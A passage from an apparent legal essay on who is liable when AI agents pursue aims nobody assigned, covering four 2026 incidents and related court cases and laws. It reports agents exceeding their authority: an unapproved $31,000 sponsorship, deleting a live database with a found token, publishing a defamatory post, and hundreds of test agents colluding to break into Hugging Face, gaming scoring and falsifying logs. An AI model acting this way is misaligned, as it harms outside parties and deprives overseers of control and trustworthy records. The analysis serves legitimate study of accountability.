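The agent promised sponsorship money to get Heyneman into the event, so this harmful step was an instrumental subgoal that served the assigned goal. But that doesn't establish that the agent had authority to take it. A human assistant given the same request could reasonably have sent messages and accepted an invitation to coffee. In Desai and Riedl's example, an assistant could spend $150 on a courier because the employer had set no price limit. An assistant would find it much harder to believe that the founder of a tiny company had silently agreed to spend $31,000.

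If Heyneman had forbidden any spending, a court wouldn't need to work out what he would reasonably have wanted. Neither the New York Times nor Yao, who relies on its article, quotes his request. The newspaper reports that the agent went "against his original instructions", which suggests that he had ruled out such a payment. Yao writes that the agent had gone "beyond" them, which would also fit a request that never mentioned money.

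The sponsorship may have bound Heyneman anyway. To rely on apparent authority, the businessman would have to point to something Heyneman did that suggested the agent could make such a deal. Under the tool view in American contract statutes, the deal would probably bind Heyneman unless the businessman had reason to know that something was wrong. The article doesn't establish whether the businessman knew he was negotiating with software, and a court might apply Swiss rather than American law. Heyneman's payment isn't evidence that the sponsorship was binding, because the organisers could refuse him entry without going to court.

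Heyneman used a product called Tasklet. Andrew Lee, who runs the company that makes it, told the newspaper that a user might let an AI agent draft any number of emails but require approval before it sends one. Yao would assign Heyneman part of the blame if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to make contracts. Yao would hold the company responsible if its product let agents agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation. The article doesn't report how Heyneman had set up Tasklet.

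### The deleted database at PocketOS

In late April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The AI agent was working in a *staging environment*, a separate copy of a system that programmers use for testing. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the incident took about nine seconds and began when the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it without asking. It used a token from an unrelated file, which unlocked the company's account with its cloud provider, to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The backups were stored close enough to be deleted with it.

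The agent was apparently trying to get past an obstacle to its work, so the deletion looks like another instrumental subgoal. But Brinsa doesn't describe the original task or explain how deleting a volume could have solved a credential problem. The agent may have mistaken the volume for part of the test copy, which would be a disastrous error, but one made while trying to do the job. Nothing in Brinsa's account suggests that the agent had dropped its task for something else.

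The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, so a human in its place would have lacked actual authority. Brinsa stresses that the agent "never exceeded the access it had been handed", and that access usually determines how much damage is possible. This is a good reason to restrict tokens, but access is different from permission. A clerk who finds the safe's key in a colleague's desk can open the safe but has no authority to empty it. In the Morrisons case, the UK Supreme Court likewise treated Skelton's access to the payroll data as only an opportunity. The agent also found the token in an unrelated file, so it is doubtful that PocketOS had "handed" it over.

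The rules on scope of employment would matter mainly to outsiders, such as a car rental firm that lost its bookings and had grounds to sue in tort. An employee who deletes a database while trying to fix a fault is normally still doing the job. If a court treated PocketOS like an employer, the company couldn't escape liability by showing it had forbidden the deletion, as the bus company in *Limpus* couldn't.

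The customer might not need the comparison with an employer, because it could argue that PocketOS was careless to leave such a powerful token where the agent could find it and to keep the backups so close to the data. PocketOS could in turn complain that its cloud provider deleted the volume without asking for a second confirmation.

The agent later wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated, which suggests that it had the rules available or could at least retrieve them. The confession is weak evidence of the agent's goal, because the agent wrote it after the damage was obvious.

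### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change that might have made the library slightly faster. Shambaugh rejected it because only human contributors could work on that issue, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

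In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the 1,100-word post defamatory and reports that the agent's posts contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology, and its operator then came forward anonymously. The operator had used OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents, and had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

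The agent's personality file contained instructions not to "stand down" if it was right, to push back against people who tried to intimidate it, and to champion free speech. The file also barred it from behaving offensively or leaking private information, and described everything else as "fair game".

Shambaugh thinks the agent wrote the post to shame him into accepting its code. If so, shaming him was an instrumental subgoal, because the operator wanted the agent to contribute code and Shambaugh was preventing that. The bus driver in *Limpus* similarly blocked a rival to win passengers. But if the agent was only retaliating, the post did nothing for the operator's project and looks more like Skelton's vendetta. The agent linked to the post in the discussion where Shambaugh had rejected its code, which is consistent with either explanation.

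The personality file makes a frolic harder to establish. An operator who tells an agent to push back wants more from it than bug fixes, and under section 7.07 an act is a frolic only if the employee didn't mean it to serve any purpose of the employer. But the operator doesn't know when the lines about not standing down and free speech entered the file. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to edit the file, so the agent may have written part of its own instructions. Even if it did, the operator chose software that could do this and paid little attention to the result.

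The agent's authority is also uncertain. The operator gave it very broad discretion, including permission to "respond how you want", but a reasonable human assistant would have understood that the rule against offensive behaviour prohibited a personal attack. Shambaugh could argue that the operator ratified the post by running the agent for six more days and leaving the post online. The operator could reply that they had told the agent to "act more professional", which sounds more like disapproval.

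All of this assumes that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the chance of that at 75%, with a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI agent. In an earlier post, Shambaugh used the account's activity records to show that the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. That is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could have sent it an order at any time. If the operator did order the attack, then they used software to publish it, and there is no unstated subgoal to analyse.

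The operator's statement doesn't settle this, because it is anonymous and its author has a reason to play down their part. In Shambaugh's copy, it also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", but without that word they are admitting that they directed the agent's responses.

Yao treats the incident as mixed. The operator delegated a lawful task, but the agent moved towards a new aim when it wrote the attack, then published the post without approval. Yao might put most of the liability on a developer or deployer whose system allowed this. But the operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh would have to find out which model wrote the post, and whether the fault lay in that model, in OpenClaw or in the personality file. To sue the operator,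 Shambaugh would first have to identify them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test its models' ability to attack software. Each AI agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target program by exploiting one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their tasks.

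The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They obtained login credentials and reached several private database records and code repositories before Hugging Face shut the last of them out on 13 July. They also took over computing resources belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

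ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked through the specified weakness. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these impossible tasks. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, writes that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They kept working because they believed that the records of their actions would be checked during scoring and that answers obtained in the wrong way would be rejected. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

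OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. It had AI agents label the reasons given in the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
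|---|---|
| To get information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get shared computing resources or credentials | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. The main one was the scoring system for about 60% of them, and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail and found the two motives hard to tell apart.

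Authority is a much easier question. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness in the target program, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond this. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A human who thought this could not claim to have reasonably believed they had permission.

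### What the assigned goal was

Whether the break-in was a frolic depends on how a court describes the agents' goal. If the goal was to get a passing score, breaking in to learn how the scoring worked would be a means to that goal, even though it was forbidden and turned out to be unnecessary.

But OpenAI had specified a method as well as a result. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, it delegated both an action (attacking the program through a particular weakness) and the state of the world that action should produce. An agent that got the hidden data some other way would have completed only half of that task. OpenAI was also testing what its models could do, so a faked pass would have misled it. On this description, the break-in was a step towards a substituted goal, which was to appear to succeed at a task the agents believed they couldn't do.

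The second description fits the instructions better, but that doesn't mean a court should treat the agents like employees on a frolic. Suppose a security firm sets its staff a practical exam, and some of them break into another company to find out how the firm will mark it. Those employees probably want to protect their own jobs or pay, which are personal ends. An AI agent has no career to protect, and its pursuit of a pass came from some combination of OpenAI's training and its instructions, which said that any other method would fail. This makes it harder to say that the agents were acting for themselves.

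Some agents went further and gave up their own chance of passing by running experiments that could end their attempts, so that the others could learn more about the scoring. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, but other agents urged it on, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These agents were helping one another cheat on OpenAI's test, so it is hard to find any purpose of OpenAI's that they served. By contrast, an employee who neglects their own work to help a colleague usually still serves the employer.

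METR found two possible sources for this behaviour. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and the agents may also have mistaken messages on the board for instructions. In the second case, an agent could have joined the attack because it treated another agent as someone it should obey. METR did not investigate the training, so its findings can't establish how far OpenAI itself had produced the aim.

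The distinction between an instrumental and a substituted goal may matter less here than in the other incidents, because OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user. Yao would shift liability from the user to the developer after a frolic, but here they are the same company. *Bushey*'s approach would also support holding OpenAI liable without any inquiry into purpose, because attacks on outside computers are a characteristic risk of launching tens of thousands of agents to practise hacking, much as damage to a dock is a risk of housing sailors beside it.

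Hugging Face could also argue that OpenAI was careless. On 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some evaluations and fixed the weakness, then approved a restart on 7 July. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that it could test the models' abilities. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the attack's steps. These facts bear on California's allegation, made in a lawsuit, that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

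### How reliable the accounts are

News reports about AI agents tend to cover the ones that caused trouble. The article on Heyneman also mentions an engineer, Kyle Wild, whose agent pays his parking tickets and texts his friends, but these routine tasks would not make news on their own. The article reports that Swiss police briefly arrested Heyneman over a gadget he had left in a hotel lobby, which is interesting but has nothing to do with his agent's authority. Without a count of the tasks that went well, such reports can't show how often AI agents exceed their instructions.

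METR's investigation comes closer to giving a rate. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched, but that total includes agents that never found the message board and so had no opportunity to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined, but most of them had gone looking for ways to cheat. Neither figure would help a company estimate the chance that its purchasing agent will use a stranger's password.

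The people who supplied the accounts also had interests in them. Heyneman had a reason to blame the software for a bill he couldn't pay. Shambaugh was the target of the attack he investigated, although he set out evidence on both sides. Brinsa wrote about PocketOS five months after the deletion, in an essay for a consultancy arguing that companies use talk of "rogue" AI as an excuse.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has a similar suspicion. According to Brinsa, he said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. That may be true of some cases, but Brinsa accepts that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules, and METR's records show that the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke theirs too.

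OpenAI had a great deal at stake in METR's investigation, and it set the period that the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report posted on a discussion forum, still objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the agency that investigates American air crashes.

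The investigators also relied on AI to read roughly 1,300 very long records. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

In about 7% of the records, agents had also falsified some of the logged actions. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but the incident exposes another weakness in Yao's log test, because an AI agent may alter its own log. The agents showed no sign of trying to change their written reasoning, which is why so many of their admissions survived.

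Second-hand reports can introduce further errors. The technology news site Ars Technica admitted that its article about the attack on Shambaugh attributed AI-invented quotations to him.

### Comparison with the experiments

Despite their faults, these reports weaken the objection that AI agents break rules only in scenarios written by researchers. Nobody designed Heyneman's request or PocketOS's testing system to provoke misconduct. ExploitGym was a test, but Hugging Face, a real company, was not part of it.

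The incidents also support one of the clearest experimental findings, by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, that models took forbidden shortcuts much more often when the permitted route was blocked. The PocketOS agent had a credential problem, MJ Rathbun had just had its code rejected, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks they couldn't complete. The account of the Davos sponsorship mentions no such obstacle.

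In the same experiments, two models took fewer shortcuts when they had an approved way to report that a task was stuck. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none that did so. One of these agents noted that there was "No user". A reporting channel might have prevented the attack, but that is a guess, since the experiment was small and the agents made little effort to find a way to report.

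The experiments differ from the incidents in other ways. The clearest substituted goals in the laboratory came from models that sabotaged work they considered unethical. At Hugging Face, some agents had ethical doubts, but nearly all of them carried on. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. The experiments also mostly tested one AI agent at a time, or a single handover from one agent to another, so they would not have shown how hundreds of agents took up an aim from a shared message board.

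Like the experiments, a single well-documented incident can help to show what a company should have foreseen. After the PocketOS incident, a company that leaves a powerful token within an agent's reach will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the result. Developers have had other warnings too. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reports that Anthropic's models also breached other organisations during testing, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

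METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations. If the companies also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, courts and insurers could begin to estimate how often AI agents choose unauthorised means.

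## How courts and legislatures have assigned responsibility for AI conduct nobody ordered

In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents, as McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The best-known rulings concern a chatbot, a hiring system and a shopping assistant, and none required a judge to decide who is responsible for a subgoal that software chose. Legislators have gone further by adopting or proposing rules that make responsibility depend less on where a system's aims came from.

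### A chatbot's wrong answer about refunds

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets, flew and then applied, but Air Canada refused to pay.

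The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement that the other person reasonably relied on. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

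Air Canada was asking for more protection than it would have had with a human at an information desk, since employers are normally liable for what such employees tell customers. The ruling is therefore a sensible answer to the claim that software should be held responsible for itself. But Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had taken such care could try to distinguish its case. The chatbot also only answered a question and had no plan or assigned goal to depart from, so the ruling is more useful to someone misled by an AI agent's description of a chair than to a company whose agent started trading chairs.

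### When the "agent" is a software company

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform of the software company Workday and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Federal discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers decided whom to hire.

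In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed *Mobley v Workday* to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Employers had allegedly handed Workday one of their traditional functions, rejecting applicants. One rejection reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The judge saw no reason to treat software that makes such decisions differently from people who make them, because employers could otherwise avoid discrimination law by automating their hiring. In May 2025, she let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

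The "agent" in this case is a company that can hold duties and pay damages, so Judge Lin did not need to decide whether a program can be a legal agent. Her approach could apply to the chair order if the buyer had outsourced its purchasing to a firm that ran the AI agent as a service. It fits less well if the buyer bought the tool and ran it itself. The word "agent" also has a particular purpose in discrimination statutes, and a court might not give it the same meaning in a contract dispute.

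Mobley's case is also closer to the subject of unassigned aims because presumably nobody told the software to prefer younger applicants. If it did prefer them, it probably learned to do so from data, and the OECD would call that preference an implicit objective. Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on *disparate impact*, which concern practices that exclude a protected group disproportionately and without enough justification. Such a claim does not depend on whether a person, a program or nobody chose the aim.

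### Who entered Amazon's website

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's own computer and loads a page from Amazon, and the assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the page. Amazon tried to stop the assistant with technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued Perplexity.

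Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute, both of which concern accessing a computer without permission. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces this reasoning to *Power Ventures*, under which a platform can shut out a third party even if users consent.

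If that ruling had survived, a user could not have given an AI agent permission that the website's owner had withdrawn. But the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal and vacated it on 4 August. It held that Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, and that the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon because it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

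On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit goes back to the district court. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, so it did not rule on whether a user's permission is enough. The judges also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does.

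Perplexity had argued that any intention to enter Amazon's protected pages belonged to the user, because the assistant acted at the user's direction. That argument is reasonable when the user asks for a particular item and gets it. But suppose the purchasing agent in the chair order runs in a browser like Comet and uses a stranger's password to read a rival's prices. The developer's servers never contact the rival, so the developer has not accessed anything. The company has perhaps accessed the rival's account through its tool, but not intentionally, as the CFAA requires. The tool is not a person, so possibly nobody has broken the statute.

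*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, quotes law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an AI agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable". The warning fairly describes laws that require someone to have intended the act, but it is too strong if it includes civil claims such as negligence, which the Ninth Circuit expressly left alone.

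The ruling also makes liability depend on which computer sends a request. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that offer AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other people's websites. A developer that follows this advice may reduce its risk under the CFAA without changing the aims its agent adopts. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine more closely what providers do to help their users. He thinks that at some still undefined point the provider will count as the one who acted.

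### California's case against OpenAI

OpenAI both developed and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in does not raise the question of which company was behind the software. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on the law of *public nuisance*, which allows officials to stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the public shares, such as health and safety.

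The state bases its case on decisions made by people at OpenAI, and does not argue that the agents were the company's employees or had its authority. It alleges that those people tested models they knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws, removed safeguards that the public versions have, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests, has admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, and has withheld details of those incidents from investigators.

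The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", then describes OpenAI's models as unpredictable and often willing to take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". Both allegations can be true, because OpenAI could have known that its agents were likely to attack something without being able to predict that they would choose Hugging Face. The phrase about assigned tasks also describes instrumental subgoals, though METR's findings suggest that many agents had moved from doing the task to appearing to have done it. The state doesn't need to settle why the agents acted, because their reasons hardly matter if OpenAI should have expected them to break out.

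OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in a press statement, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Its spokesman Drew Pusateri described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what its models had done, and said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified.

This may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it could backfire as a legal defence, because if every laboratory has identified a danger, OpenAI could foresee it. OpenAI might still argue that its precautions were as good as anyone's. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care but don't have to accept it as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive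 weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time.

Even if California wins completely, Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for compensation, because the state is asking for penalties and court orders.

### A defence that California has removed

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants in private lawsuits from asserting as a defence that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. The bar applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system. The law uses the newer definition of AI, which refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", so it clearly covers an agent that chose its own aim.

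Under AB 316, the injured person still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim, and the defendant may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the rival sues over its leaked prices, the company can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent itself decided to use the password, but it can argue that no sensible company would have expected a purchasing program to do that. Judges may find these arguments hard to separate because both point to the software's independence. The second is narrower, since the company has to support it with evidence about what people knew of such systems.

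AB 316's effect on an argument about frolics is less clear. If a court treated the company like an employer, the company might reply that the chair trading had nothing to do with its business, which sounds a lot like saying that the agent acted autonomously. But in an ordinary case about an employee's conduct, the injured person has to show that the employee was acting within the scope of employment, so a company that points out the lack of such proof isn't really raising a defence. A court could go either way, but the better reading is probably that AB 316 leaves the argument available, because its text addresses who or what caused the harm and doesn't create vicarious liability where none existed.

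### Federal officials and bills in Congress

The Trump administration has argued for relying on existing liability law rather than new rules. Stanciuc quotes the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In October a White House group on superintelligence told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. According to Brinsa, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts that systems described as out of control really were. The FTC can act against *unfair* practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. It doesn't have to show that anyone intended the injury, so a company gains little by telling the agency that its software formed the goal itself.

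Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make AI developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft that would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, a court would have to decide what limits were reasonable, which depends largely on what the developer could expect its model to do. The bill suits an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it suits the chair order less well because using a password left in the open takes little hacking ability and trading chairs takes none. Trahan's draft would avoid the argument about care. But a developer could then have to pay because a customer left a powerful token within an agent's reach, as PocketOS apparently did, unless the final text let the developer shift part of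 the loss to that customer.

### Europe's rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they took care. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

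The directive comes close to having a rule on goals nobody assigned. Courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. A developer therefore can't escape liability by showing that its AI agent formed a harmful subgoal after it was sold. A substantial change through a software update can also count as putting a new product on the market, which matters for AI agents whose developers replace the underlying model every few months.

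Foreseeability still matters, though less. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. That is much harder than showing that the manufacturer itself didn't expect the problem. After the published experiments on blackmail and forbidden shortcuts, a developer would struggle to prove that such tendencies were undiscoverable.

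The directive's main weakness is the short list of losses that it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property that someone uses only for professional purposes doesn't count, and neither does data used for such purposes. Here is how the four 2026 incidents would fare if European law applied to them:

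| Incident | Main loss | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Davos sponsorship | Money Heyneman owed or paid | Not covered, because the loss was purely financial |
| PocketOS | A company's business data | Not covered |
| Attack on Scott Shambaugh | Reputation | Not covered without medically recognised psychological harm |
| Hugging Face | A company's systems and data | Not covered |

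A family whose AI agent deleted its photographs would have a stronger claim. But for most of the losses that AI agents have caused, Europeans would have to rely on contract law or their country's ordinary rules on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### How precisely a company must foresee the harm

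California's complaint, AB 316 and the Hawley-Murphy bill all lead to an argument about what someone could have foreseen. Foreseeability is attractive for courts that deal with AI agents because it concerns the knowledge of people and companies, so nobody has to decide what the software believed or whom it meant to serve. It can also apply to both a developer and a deployer.

Whether an accident counts as foreseeable depends on how one describes it, as two British cases about burns show. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if an explosion wasn't. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a bath of very hot liquid, and a chemical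 reaction nobody had known about threw the liquid over a worker. The Court of Appeal found the employer not liable because, although a splash was foreseeable, the judges considered an eruption a different kind of accident.

California's Supreme Court dealt with the same difficulty in *Cabral v Ralphs Grocery* (2011). A truck driver stopped beside a motorway for a snack, and another driver hit the truck and died. To decide whether the truck driver owed a duty of care, the court asked in general terms whether stopping there could foreseeably lead to a collision. It left most details of the accident to the jury, which had to decide whether the truck driver had been careless.

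For the purchasing agent that used a stranger's password, a lawyer could choose among at least three descriptions:

| What the company had to foresee | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| The AI agent might harm someone | Yes, and the same is true of almost any tool |
| The AI agent might use a password it found if it couldn't otherwise meet its price limit | Probably yes, after the experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026 |
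| The AI agent would open this rival's price list on Wednesday | No, and nobody could ever foresee this |

The first description would make companies responsible for everything, and the third would make them responsible for nothing. The second is the most useful because it matches a precaution a company could take. A company that keeps stray passwords away from its AI agent prevents the intrusion, whichever rival the password belongs to. As a working rule, a court could ignore any detail that would not have changed what a careful company did.

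Foreseeability then often leads to the same result as the law on frolics. Experiments and incident reports offer much more evidence of AI agents breaking rules to finish a job than of agents dropping the job for something else, so a company has more reason to foresee the password incident than the chair trading. If the company had no warning of the trading, the buyer hurt by the broken chair might lose a negligence claim against it, just as the victim of a clerk's frolic would lose a claim against the employer.

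The frolic test and the foreseeability test lead to different results once a company has had a warning. Suppose the company sees on Monday that its AI agent has been trading chairs, and does nothing. If the agent trades again on Tuesday, the trading could still be a frolic because it serves no purpose of the company's. But it is now foreseeable, and the company would probably be liable for its own carelessness. OpenAI is in a similar position if California can prove that the company missed signs of earlier escapes. Foreseeability is the better test here because it gives a company a reason to read its logs.

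A disadvantage of requiring foreseeability is that the first people injured by a new kind of behaviour may get no compensation. Their injuries make the behaviour foreseeable, which helps people injured later. Vicarious liability treats early and later victims alike, because a business can be liable for harm characteristic of its activities, as in *Bushey*, even if it took every reasonable precaution.

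Foreseeability can't replace authority in contract cases either. A company could easily foresee that its AI agent might sign a bad three-year deal, but that alone doesn't make it fair for a supplier that had read the company's $20,000 limit to enforce the deal. The UN's model law comes closest to using foreseeability for contracts, and under that law, what the supplier knew also matters.

### The burden on deployers

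Many deployers would object that these rules burden them too heavily. A small shop that uses an AI agent to order stock didn't train the model and can't inspect it, and an update may change the agent's behaviour overnight. Yet AB 316 applies in the same words to the developer and to anyone who only "used" the AI. The Ninth Circuit had a related concern when it declined to read the CFAA in a way that might make users criminals. According to MediaPost, the judges also warned that barring Perplexity from Amazon's site would reduce shoppers' choice and hold back a new technology without good reason.

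The objection is weaker against AB 316 than it first appears. A shop that took reasonable care should win a negligence claim, and it can point to the developer's share of the fault. The shop's main cost is defending the lawsuit. Judges can dismiss a case early on a simple legal defence, but arguments about what was foreseeable usually require documents and expert witnesses, and a shop might settle a weak claim to avoid paying for them. Small businesses would benefit from a clear list of precautions that count as reasonable care, such as spending caps and approval for anything that can't be undone.

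The strictest rules are aimed at companies that make or supply AI products rather than businesses that only use them. Trahan's draft concerns developers. The EU's directive makes manufacturers, importers and some sellers liable, but not a business that uses a product without substantially modifying it. The liable companies can't exclude their liability to the injured person by contract. The objection has more force against the proposal to treat every user as an employer, because a careful shop would then have to pay for harm it could not practically have prevented.

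Deployers also sometimes could have done more than they admit. Heyneman could perhaps have required his approval for every message, and PocketOS could have stored its backups elsewhere, without predicting what their agents would do. A deployer has a much better excuse if the product offered no such control, or if the agent got around a control that worked as its developer had described. In those cases the developer is the more sensible defendant. A negligence rule can reach that result, but only if the injured person can find out which company controlled what, and the companies being sued usually hold that evidence.
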